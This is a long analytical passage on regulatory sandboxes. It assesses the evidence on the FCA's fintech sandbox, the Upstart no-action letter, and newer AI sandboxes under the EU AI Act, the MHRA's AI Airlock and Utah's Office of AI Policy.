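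### Whether entry helped firms raise money

In a more careful comparison, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. Entry also made firms more likely to survive and increased the number of patents they obtained.

An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), describes the funding analysis in detail. It uses data on investment deals from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts by then, but the main analysis covers only 56 because it excludes large companies and firms with missing information.

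The cohorts entered at different times between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Suppose one start-up entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018. The FCA judged both good enough for the sandbox, but during 2017 only the first had entered. If the first firm's funding rose that year relative to the second's, the sandbox is a plausible cause. This is again the difference-in-differences method, but the comparison group is future members instead of non-members.

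In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1 percent chance of raising capital. Entering the sandbox increased that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50 percent. It also increased the amount raised by 15 percent, which would be about $700,000 on the average deal.

These two results look inconsistent. If firms raise money 50 percent more often and the deals stay the same size, the total should rise by about 50 percent too. The difference probably comes from the formula. Firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers measured funding as

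ln(1 + amount raised).

A firm that goes from nothing to $1 million adds 0.69 to this measure if amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. The size of the estimate therefore depends partly on the unit, so the 15 percent is not a reliable guide to how many extra dollars firms received. The direction of the result is more reliable, because methods designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase. The 50 percent figure is easier to interpret.

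The researchers then compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that never entered. The estimates were almost the same.

### What the timing of entry can and cannot prove

Comparing earlier with later entrants removes some of the selection effect. All the firms applied and the FCA accepted all of them, so a quality they share cannot explain why the earlier entrants raised more money. The researchers also accounted for each firm's normal level of funding and for good and bad periods in each industry. Firms about to enter were not already raising more money than those that would enter later. In a separate analysis, the researchers accounted for changes in each investor's spending, and the effect remained.

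But firms choose when to apply, and the FCA admits only those that are ready to test. A start-up often looks for investors at that stage too, because it has a working product to show them and needs money to sell it, so it might have raised the money that year without the sandbox. The absence of a rise before entry does not rule this out, since a firm may become ready for investors and for the sandbox at the same time. The comparison with firms that never entered has a similar weakness, because a firm of the same age in the same industry may still be a year away from a finished product and so would not raise money that year.

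The method is also poorly suited to measuring long-term effects, because the comparison group shrinks as the later firms enter, until none are left. The estimated benefit was largest in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. This could mean that the sandbox brought funding forward rather than increasing it permanently.

### Why investors might prefer sandbox firms

Cornelli and colleagues thought a stamp of approval from the regulator and lower legal costs explained the increase better than publicity did. Young and small firms, which investors usually know least about, gained the most. Entrants also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of American investors, who might have relied on the FCA's judgment because they knew little about the firms. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because they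 needed less help from the case officer.

The evidence against publicity as an explanation is weaker. The researchers conceded that publicity could also help small and young firms most, because fewer investors have heard of them.

Funding rose within the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so investors seem to have responded at least partly to admission itself. Admission can bring a firm money without changing its conduct. Help from a case officer is more likely to change conduct. One firm told the FCA that regular discussions had led it to adopt more rigorous policies, but funding data cannot show how common this was.

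### Whether the sandbox picks better firms

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the quality of the firms from the effect of the sandbox. They matched each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up from the same industry, founded in the same year, and estimated an equation of the form

outcome = β × (ever admitted) + γ × (already entered) + other factors.

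The first coefficient, β, measures how sandbox firms differ from similar outsiders, which Hellmann and colleagues call screening. The second, γ, measures how sandbox firms change after entry, which they call momentum.

Hellmann and colleagues found that sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, against 11 at the matched firms, and raised capital in 17 percent of quarters, against 13 percent. The sandbox seems to attract or select stronger firms, as critics of simple before-and-after figures would expect. In their main analysis, they found no statistically significant change in size or funding after entry.

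This seems to contradict Cornelli and colleagues, but the two sets of results are compatible.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Change in the quarterly chance of raising capital, compared with later entrants | +3.1 points | +2.1 points, not significant |
| Change in the quarterly chance of raising capital, compared with matched outsiders | +3.3 points | −0.9 points, not significant |

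The statistics that Hellmann and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so their data fit a 3-point increase as well as they fit no change. They did not find momentum, but they had too few firms to rule it out. When they looked only at sandbox firms, they found weak signs that entrants had taken on more staff.

The studies also covered different periods. Hellmann and colleagues followed firms for up to three years after entry. Cornelli and colleagues' data ended soon after the last cohort entered, so their average gives more weight to the early quarters, when the effect was strongest, and would show a temporary boost more clearly. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the two teams adjusted for firms' age and location in different ways.

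The sandbox most likely admits stronger firms and then makes it easier for them to raise money for a year or two. The effect on fundraising is less certain, because both studies are small and neither can fully account for when firms choose to apply.

### Effects on other firms in the industry

Hellmann and colleagues also looked at start-ups outside the sandbox. For each additional firm that entered the sandbox, its industry had about 9 percent more new high-growth start-ups six months later and about 4 percent more firms raising capital after a year. There was no such pattern in the quarters before a firm entered, which makes it less likely that sandbox firms were simply joining industries that were already booming.

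Other firms may imitate what the regulator has accepted. The FCA once agreed to let a crowdfunding platform's investors certify themselves by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. The founders of a later platform would know that the regulator was likely to accept the same arrangement.

The evidence for this wider effect is only suggestive. It covers just 23 industries for new firms and 18 for funding, and most individual quarters showed no significant change. Entrepreneurs may also have applied to the sandbox because they correctly expected their industry to grow. If the effect is real, comparisons with outsiders understate what the sandbox did for funding, just as they may have understated the effect of 33/50. The regulator's decisions would also matter more, because other firms could copy an arrangement that turned out to protect customers badly.

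### The missing evidence on harm

None of these studies measures whether sandbox firms treated their customers better or caused less harm. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed ten years of experience and concluded that the available research could not show whether anyone other than the participating firms had benefited. Allen is a law professor and a long-standing critic of sandboxes, but Cornelli and colleagues also say that their findings do not necessarily mean sandboxes make society better off, and that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen in June 2026 and drawing on Allen's work, still found "scant empirical evidence" of wider benefits.

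In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA said its support might encourage firms to be more open with the regulator and to treat customers fairly, but that it did not have enough evidence to claim this. It had examined the advice given by two firms that had used a related service for automated financial advice. Both took care to screen out unsuitable customers, but the FCA found that they could improve how they applied the rules on disclosing costs and how they worded their reports. With only two firms and no comparison group, the FCA could not tell whether its help had made a difference.

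A few sandbox tests measured how customers fared. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app that moved money into savings according to automatic rules. Its users saved about 20 percent more than similar customers who were not in the trial. Another firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa, at rates between 5 and 50 percent better than the best alternative. These results suggest some products were useful, but they provide little evidence about safety, because a cheap transfer service can still lose its customers' money and the FCA chose which tests to describe.

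The FCA also reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, which is useful evidence about practice. But Allen points out that the agency judged its success in protecting consumers partly by the fact that it had worked with firms to design safeguards. Judging whether the safeguards worked would require knowing how many customers lost money or complained, and whether the firms kept up their precautions after the test ended and the case officer moved on.

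A better study would compare sandbox firms with rejected applicants that launched anyway and with similar firms that never applied. It would count complaints, rule breaches and customers' losses in each group, relative to the number of customers. The FCA is well placed to do this because it knows whom it turned down and supervises the firms that later obtained authorization. In 2019 it promised to collect more information so that it could compare sandbox firms more clearly with firms it had not supported. Its ten-year report lists the 50 percent and 15 percent funding results among its key statistics.

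Survival rates are a poor substitute for such a study. Customers can suffer when a financial firm collapses, so the higher survival rate of sandbox firms may have spared some customers harm. But a firm can treat its customers badly for years and stay in business, and more funding lets it reach more of them.

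## 2016 to 2024: What regulators learned from financial sandboxes, and the charge of capture

A sandbox that did nothing to improve the firms inside it could still protect the public if the regulator learned from it which rules to change. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank, argued that sandboxes show officials how different rules affect businesses. Critics worry that officials who work closely with firms also pick up the firms' view of which risks matter.

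### How a test could improve a rule

Suppose a start-up wants to run a website where investors lend to small businesses, and no existing rule fits it. The regulator lets the site take 200 investors for six months. The firm reports how many borrowers default, and the regulator's staff notice that many investors thought their money was guaranteed. The regulator then requires every lending site to warn investors that they can lose their money, which is the only step that helps the customers of firms that never entered the sandbox.

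Kenya's Capital Markets Authority likewise let Pezesha, a platform on which investors lend to small and medium-sized businesses, operate outside the existing rules, and used the test to write guidelines for this kind of crowdfunding. Dubai's financial regulator studied an online investment adviser called Sarwa during its test and then wrote rules that let its products onto the market. Malaysia's central bank drew on its sandbox when writing a policy on checking customers' identities online. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which reports all three cases, describes the rules in Kenya and Dubai but not what officials learned from the tests that they would otherwise have missed.

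*Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022) provides similar evidence from the UK, drawing on FCA documents and interviews with 21 financial technology firms, 15 of them sandbox participants. Several firms said their test had helped shape the FCA's position on their kind of product. An FCA official also said earlier experimentation had "proved invaluable" when the agency worked on a framework for cryptoassets.

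But the FCA's tests were not scientific experiments. To compare two rules, a regulator would have to apply each to a similar group of firms, and the FCA did not set out to do this. It also admitted firms that wanted supervision and were ready for it, so their results may be a poor guide to what happens when less careful firms sell the same product. The UK study warns that officials may treat such tests as more rigorous than they are.

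### How often a test led to a new rule

The World Bank counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. About 56 percent dated from 2018 or 2019, according to a separate summary (World Bank, 2020). In its review, the World Bank reported that about 50 percent of surveyed regulators had changed a regulation because of live testing and 36 percent had given firms full authorization.

These percentages describe far fewer than 73 sandboxes. They come from the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) by the World Bank and CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people. Of the 62 regulators approached, only 31 replied, and many of those skipped questions. The percentages are consistent with seven and five answers out of 14. On a broader question, which covered advice desks and business accelerators as well as sandboxes, 11 regulators said that a program for innovators had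 led to a regulatory change and 13 said that none had.

Regulators with a success to report may also have been more likely to reply. CGAP and the World Bank kept each country's answers confidential, so outsiders cannot check which rules changed or in which direction. A regulator could truthfully answer "yes" whether it had added or removed a customer protection. The survey's organizers themselves wrote in CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* that there was "little quantitative evidence" of sandboxes driving substantial regulatory changes. The World Bank review's figures are old, but people still rely on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) repeats the review's count of 73 sandboxes.

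Regulators were more positive about what their staff had learned. In another survey cited by the World Bank, about 73 percent said a sandbox had helped them build expertise in financial technology, and about 85 percent said it had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable. Sandboxes probably did help in these ways, but a regulator might learn as much by talking to firms. Some officials told the World Bank that open discussion with firms had led to the rule changes. In the UK, firms said they settled nearly all regulatory questions with the FCA before their tests began.

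Singapore's experience supports the same conclusion. Its financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75 percent of the applications ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without a sandbox test. Regulators can give such guidance more cheaply through an advice desk than through a sandbox. CGAP reports that regulators' programs for innovators used between one and 25 full-time staff and cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million. A sandbox is therefore most worth paying for when officials need data that only a live test can produce.

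### The Upstart no-action letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) obtained such data from Upstart, a company whose software determines whether people get loans and at what interest rate. Upstart used machine learning and information that lenders do not usually consider, such as applicants' education and work history. This could help people with short credit records, but it could also disadvantage some racial groups, because education and employment differ between groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race.

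In September 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, in which staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB did not yet have a formal sandbox, but the arrangement worked much like one. Upstart got some legal protection and in return agreed to check its model for risks to consumers and share the results.

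The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* (August 2019) reports Upstart's comparison of its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower (for example, 16.8 percent instead of 20 percent). It approved people with credit scores from 620 to 660, just below the level lenders prefer, about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

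A similar percentage increase in approvals for every group does not close a gap between them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the new model approves 27 percent more in both.

| | Traditional model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 500 | 635 |
| Approved in group B | 300 | 381 |
| Difference | 200 | 254 |
| Group B's approvals as a share of group A's | 60% | 60% |

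More people in both groups get loans, and the ratio between the groups stays the same, but the difference in numbers grows. In its fair-lending test, Upstart checked whether its model produced larger disparities than the traditional one, and found none that required further analysis under the agreed plan. Upstart had also tested the traditional model for discrimination. But comparing the two models could not show whether a third model would have treated applicants more equally than either.

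The CFPB warned that it had not replicated Upstart's analysis and was not endorsing the company, but others were less careful. The same day, Upstart introduced the 27 percent figure with "According to the CFPB," although the figure came from Upstart's own analysis. The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* described the results as initial evidence of wider access to credit without significant disparities by race or sex. The World Bank's review went further and said the tests had shown that Upstart complied with lending laws.

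In November 2020, the CFPB issued a new three-year letter that went further than the first by promising that the agency itself would not bring a discrimination case over the model while the letter was in force. Upstart had to report significant changes to the model before making them, and in April 2022 it told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to review them, but Upstart did not want to wait and asked to end the arrangement. The CFPB ended it that June.

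The termination order contradicts the World Bank's account. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the CFPB said nearly five years after the first letter that it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law. The CFPB's new leaders were skeptical of such arrangements and had a reason to stress this one's weaknesses. But the agency had already admitted in 2019, under leaders who favored the program, that it had not replicated the results.

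The CFPB had hoped to learn about the use of unusual data in lending, and it did get figures it would not otherwise have had. But neither its 2019 update nor its 2022 announcement mentions any rule or guidance based on them. In September 2022, the CFPB ended its no-action letter policy and the sandbox policy it had added later. Independent Banker's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* reports that the agency thought the policies had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers and had not been transparent enough.

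### What outsiders could verify about Upstart

The public could not check Upstart's 2019 figures, but one outside law firm, Relman Colfax, later got enough access to examine its model. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, and the Student Borrower Protection Center were worried that using educational data would lead to discrimination. They and Upstart agreed to have Relman Colfax, which specializes in civil rights, monitor Upstart's lending.

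In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model acted as a close substitute for race or another protected characteristic. It did find disparities in approvals for Black applicants. It also found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but considered them too small to pursue.

These findings do not prove that the 2019 figures were wrong, since the monitor used different tests on later versions of the model. But the monitor identified an alternative model that it thought would probably have been workable and caused smaller disparities for Black applicants. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected this model as too inaccurate, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). The company proposed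 its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* describes the resulting impasse, in which the monitor objected to the idea that a fairer model is acceptable only if it performs exactly as well as the existing one.

Upstart also updated the model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, could finish the analysis for its third report, so the monitor recommended applying its methods to future versions. The CFPB likewise asked for more review time, but Upstart wanted to change its software faster than the agency could check it.

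This third-party audit produced better public evidence about discrimination than the no-action letter did. The audit happened because two advocacy groups pressed the company and the company agreed, so the letter deserves little credit for it.

### Three routes to capture

In the Upstart case, a regulator relied on a company's own analysis, but capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, also requires regulation that repeatedly favors the industry over the public. A sandbox could lead to capture in three ways.

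**Dependence on firms for information.** A firm usually understands its product better than the regulator does. Showing that this led to capture would require comparing what firms proposed with the rule the regulator adopted, then using independent data to check whether customers were harmed. The UK study provides part of this evidence. Firms said that they, not the FCA, did most of the interpreting of the law for their products, so they often wrote the first draft of what compliance would mean. One firm had to write its own test plan, test cases and list of risks, while officials commented.

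But firms also said that the FCA rarely compromised on the rules and that arguing for changes was pointless. Some complained that it insisted on practices that suited established companies, such as giving customers paper documents. Any favoritism there would have helped the start-ups' older competitors. Firms' discussions with the FCA are confidential, and firms do not have to explain publicly why a test failed, so outsiders cannot compare what firms asked for with what they got.

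The CFPB's conduct is also mixed evidence of capture. In 2019 it published a company's results without checking them, but in 2022 it insisted on a proper review even though this delayed the company. Regulators' dependence on firms is well documented, but there is less evidence that it has harmed the public.

An agency that has promoted a sandbox will look foolish if one of the sandbox's firms cheats customers, so it may be slow to investigate. The best evidence would compare how often a regulator punishes former sandbox firms and other firms for similar conduct. The available evidence is mostly about motive. South Korea's financial regulator judged its sandbox partly by the growth of its firms: 23 had added 225 jobs in total, 11 had attracted investment, and seven had expanded abroad or were discussing it. The FCA highlights its sandbox firms' fundraising. Officials whose program is judged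 by such figures have a reason to want the firms to grow.

German regulators decided not to open a sandbox partly because of this danger. They thought that supporting selected firms could create conflicts of interest, and promoting competition was not a main part of their legal mandate. In the 2019 survey, only five of 31 regulators listed competition among their mandates, while 25 listed consumer protection.

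Dividing the work within an agency may reduce the risk. UK firms found the FCA's enforcement officers much less welcoming than its innovation staff, and some former participants were nervous about going back to the agency with new products. This suggests that the sandbox team's enthusiasm had not spread to the enforcement staff. In January 2025 the CFPB tried another approach, issuing policies under which it would publish all applications and offer similar approvals to an applicant's competitors. This would give the agency less of a stake in any one company.

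Governments competing for financial firms might relax their rules to attract them. Evidence of this would be a regulator weakening a protection after a rival had done so, followed by firms moving in response. Regulators do admit that they want to attract firms. CGAP reports that some wanted innovators to base themselves in their market. The FCA hoped its sandbox would bring entrepreneurs and investment to the UK, and Jordan's central bank wanted to help make Jordan a regional center for financial innovation.

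Sandboxes also spread quickly, but a country can copy a program without lowering its standards, and some countries resisted the trend. France and Morocco, like Germany, chose other tools instead, and Singapore treated its sandbox as a last resort. None of this evidence shows that a country removed a protection to keep up with another, so this is the most speculative of the three routes.

### The appearance of official approval

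A sandbox could mislead the public even if the regulator stayed independent. Hilary Allen, the long-standing critic of sandboxes, argues that admission can make a risky product look officially approved. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska argued in 2021 that sandboxes can lead to a related problem, "riskwashing." According to the UK study, they meant that a superficial or narrow risk assessment can make a product seem safer than it is. An investor or customer who hears that a firm is "in the regulator's sandbox" may not realize that the test has not happened yet.

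There is good evidence that people read admission this way. Several UK firms said acceptance alone had made them credible to banks and investors. One took a hesitant insurer to meet the FCA, and the insurer then agreed to go ahead. The early rise in sandbox firms' funding is consistent with this.

Firms have also exaggerated what a regulator had approved. Payactiv, which lets employees draw wages before payday, received a sandbox order from the CFPB in 2020 that protected it from liability under one lending law. In June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it might end the order because the company had wrongly suggested that the agency endorsed its products. Payactiv then asked the agency to end the order so that the company could change its fees. The CFPB had already complained in May 2022, when it announced its new approach to innovation, that "some firms" had claimed benefits it never gave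 them, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB scraps no-action letter and compliance assistance sandbox programs* (2022) reports.

The evidence for riskwashing in Brown and Piroska's sense is weaker. The UK study found no sign that the FCA assessed sandbox firms more superficially than other applicants, and most firms found the process demanding. If the assessment is sound, investors can reasonably take some comfort from it. The study concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge of riskwashing.

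Defenders of sandboxes reply that the tests are small, so a bad product can harm only a few people. This fairly describes many FCA tests, but not every similar arrangement. In 2021, while Upstart had its no-action letter, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. Even when a test is small, the limit on customers ends once the firm is fully licensed, while the reputation it gained from the sandbox may last.

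They also point to the safeguards that regulators impose. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports that almost 70 percent of 23 regulators with sandboxes had consumer safeguards. That appears to be the 16 that described their safeguards, and the other seven may have had none or skipped the question. The World Bank adds that no jurisdiction had recorded a complaint from a customer of a sandbox firm. But many of the programs were new, so few regulators may have been collecting complaints, and the World Bank suggested surveying customers after tests.

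The most persuasive reply is that sandboxes bring firms into contact with supervisors before their products reach many people. In the UK study's questionnaire, a third of the 32 firms said they wanted to enter the sandbox to make sure they complied with the law, twice as many as wanted cheaper, easier or faster authorization. Several UK firms simplified complicated products they had planned after talking to the FCA. This is evidence of changed practice, although a simpler product is not always safer. Some firms redesigned their products to avoid triggering complex requirements, and some learned to describe them in ways that worried officials and investors less.

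The critics have the better data on whether admission to a sandbox looks like approval. The defenders have some evidence that early contact with regulators changes products, but they have not shown that it makes customers safer. The critics have not shown that customers lost money because they trusted a sandbox firm too much.

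## 2019 to 2026: Regulatory sandboxes for AI products

Data-protection regulators applied sandboxes to AI years before the EU passed the AI Act. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened one in 2019. Among its first participants was Onfido, which confirms people's identity by comparing a selfie with the photo on an official document. Onfido wanted to test whether its software made more mistakes with some ethnic groups, and needed to know how it could lawfully use customers' pictures to do so.

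Norway's data-protection authority followed with a sandbox specifically for AI. The national welfare agency entered a model for predicting how long people would stay on sick leave, which was meant to help its staff skip unnecessary meetings. The authority thought the agency could lawfully use such predictions to support its decisions, but doubted that the law let it train the model on past cases. The laws stayed fully in force in both regulators' sandboxes, and the regulators mainly advised on whether a product was legal. Later programs also looked at how well AI products worked.

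### The EU's rules for AI sandboxes

The AI Act requires each of the 27 member states to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Companies enter voluntarily. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that sandboxes are not limited to systems the Act calls "high-risk", meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care.

Under draft EU rules from December 2025, the plan that a company and the national authority agree on must cover the test's objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. The test can involve real users, and the authority can suspend it if the company cannot control a serious risk.

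A company that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it does to other people. Suppose such a company tests hiring software on real applications, and the software wrongly ranks older applicants lower. The authority cannot fine the company under the Act, but the rejected applicants can still seek compensation under other laws.

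The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports a criticism that this liability may deter companies from joining. But the liability also gives companies a reason to test carefully, and without it the people in the test would bear the cost of the companies' mistakes.

After the test, the authority writes an exit report describing what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act, and the bodies that assess products before sale must count it in the company's favor. Admission to the FCA's sandbox reassured investors informally, but an EU exit report has legal weight, so a careless report could do more damage than a careless admission. The public can read the report only if both the company and the authority agree, so a company can keep an unflattering one private.

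National authorities must also report every year to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They report on incidents, good practice and lessons, and can recommend changes to the Act. Financial regulators had no similar regular process for using the results of their tests to change rules.

The national sandboxes have produced little to report so far. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for opening them from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. According to Marcelin, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted only one running sandbox in August 2025, in Spain. Five countries were building one, and 16 had not announced plans. The Regulatory Review still counted only one in May 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also describes Denmark's as operational, probably because Denmark already had a sandbox for AI and data protection.

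In December 2025, Spain's AI agency published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its early experience with the sandbox. The guidelines can help companies that never entered the sandbox, but they are not evidence that the 12 systems in it became safer.

Companies elsewhere also have less reason to hurry to join a sandbox, because protection from fines is worth little until the main duties for high-risk systems apply. The July 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

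Marcelin warns that companies might choose the country with the least strict sandbox. With so few open, they have hardly had the chance.

Supporters of AI sandboxes often rely on figures from finance. The Future of Life Institute repeats the FCA's claim of 40 percent faster authorization without its caveats, and adds that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That gap is far larger than the effect Cornelli and colleagues found, probably because the sandbox admitted stronger firms.

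### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients. It opened the AI Airlock sandbox in 2024 to find where its rules fit AI poorly. The pilot produced four case studies and an independent evaluation of the program, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

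The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The agency chose seven of 51 applicants: TORTUS, Numan, Panakeia, Octopath, Deep X AI, Eye2Gene and a data platform run by NHS England. Their products included tools for writing clinical notes, diagnosing cancer, detecting rare eye diseases and managing obesity.

TORTUS makes software that writes up a medical consultation in the patient's electronic record. UK law classifies a medical device by its intended purpose. Makers of ordinary Class I devices can declare compliance themselves, but an independent body must assess Class IIa devices.

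TORTUS joined the MHRA's AI Airlock to work on a benchmark for when an AI note-taker goes from documenting a consultation to influencing the diagnosis. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* explains that no established benchmark existed. For example, if a patient mentions chest pain when climbing stairs, software that adds "possible angina" to the note is beginning to influence the diagnosis and may belong in Class IIa.

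TORTUS, which ran its own tests, has a commercial interest in where regulators draw the line, because that determines whether anyone outside the company has to check the product. The MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) states that the participants carried out all the testing and analysis, while the agency helped shape the questions and advised on methods. This resembles the CFPB's arrangement with Upstart, but the MHRA was more careful to present the case studies as the participants' own views. The case studies are useful for finding gaps in the rules but are much weaker evidence that a product is safe.

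The Airlock also took up the problem of companies changing their software faster than anyone can review it, which Upstart's regulator and outside monitor never solved. One possible answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without seeking new approval each time, but any other change still needs a review.

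A company might retrain its eye-disease detector every three months on new scans. The plan might allow a new version only if it finds at least 95 percent of cases in a fixed set of test images and does equally well on images from each type of camera. The plan protects patients only if the test images resemble scans of the patients the software will be used on, so the regulator has to examine the test as well as the promised score. The company would also have to watch for errors after release, which was another part of the Airlock's work.

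The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) concluded that rules should apply to an AI device throughout its life. The Airlock program's final report recommends changes to the regulations and to the support for companies, but it is not formal MHRA guidance. Patients outside the Airlock benefit only if the government or the agency acts on the recommendations.

On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, invited applications for a new Airlock on mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that some of these chatbots may fall outside medical device law because they have no medical purpose. A company that sells a therapy app has much more reason to apply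 than one whose general chatbot is used for the same thing, although the general chatbot may have far more users.

### Utah's Office of AI Policy

Utah's legislature created the Office of AI Policy in 2024. The office lets companies test AI under oversight designed for each case while it studies which new rules the state might need (Banta, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, 2026). The office can agree to reduce a company's fines, allow time to correct a violation, or relax a state requirement during the test.

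Its first agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing an app for teenagers to talk to about their mental health. The agreement gave the company time to fix certain problems before the state would penalize it.

In 2025 Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots, drawing on the office's study of them. The law requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, and restricts the sale of users' health information. It applies even to companies that never signed an agreement, so it could protect many more people than a test. But ElizaChat's agreement was only a few months old when the law passed, so lawmakers can't have learned much from it. The office's study probably mattered more, just as in finance, where discussions with firms often mattered more than live tests.

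A later agreement, which Utah announced in January 2026, went further by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system confirms that the patient is in Utah, retrieves their prescription history and asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if the answers raise no concern, and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor.

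The test covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and leaves out painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so an insurer has money at stake if the system makes mistakes.

Before the test, Doctronic reported that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug, and the agreement rate shows little about how serious the mistakes were. The 250 reviews are more relevant because they cover the task the AI performs in Utah.

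They are good at finding common errors and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 200, and the doctors notice every mistake. The chance that 250 reviews turn up none at all is

(1 − 1/200)^250 ≈ 0.29.

So the trial would still miss an error of this kind 29 percent of the time. If the system then handled 100,000 renewals, it would make about 500 dangerous mistakes. Checking a sample of later renewals would reduce this danger.

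The agreement changed practice, since Doctronic could not otherwise have used its AI this way. Whether patients are safer depends on how the AI compares with renewing through a doctor. Some patients run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment, and doctors make mistakes too. A good evaluation would count harmful renewals, missed warning signs and interrupted treatment among Doctronic's patients and among similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

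### The FCA's AI testing services

The FCA offers firms two kinds of help with AI, in addition to its original sandbox. The Supercharged Sandbox, announced in 2025, gives firms computing power and data for trying out early ideas. AI Live Testing, which began later that year, is for firms ready to use a system with real customers. These firms work with the FCA on how to judge whether the system performs well and treats customers properly. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, established banks that the FCA already supervises, whereas most firms in the original sandbox were start-ups.

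Demand for the FCA's ordinary sandbox and a related advice service is growing. Together they received 194 applications in 2025, up from 130 in 2024, and passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. AI featured in 37 percent of the most recent applications. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) notes that these figures measure demand, not results.

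The FCA also found that about 71 percent of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. This figure covers all kinds of products and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether supervision made AI products safer. The agency is now examining whether firms still use the products they tested. Its findings would be more informative if it also checked whether the firms had kept the safeguards.

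### Testing under the law and waiving the law

The US SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. The office would send each request to the agency responsible for the regulation. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

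| Program | What the company gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Guidance, and no fines under the Act if it follows that guidance in good faith | A national authority |
| AI Airlock | Advice on testing and on how the rules apply | The MHRA |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Advice on testing and on how the rules apply | The FCA |
| Utah | Negotiated relief from state penalties or requirements | The Office of AI Policy |
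| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | A waiver of federal regulations for up to ten years | The White House office, which could overrule an agency |

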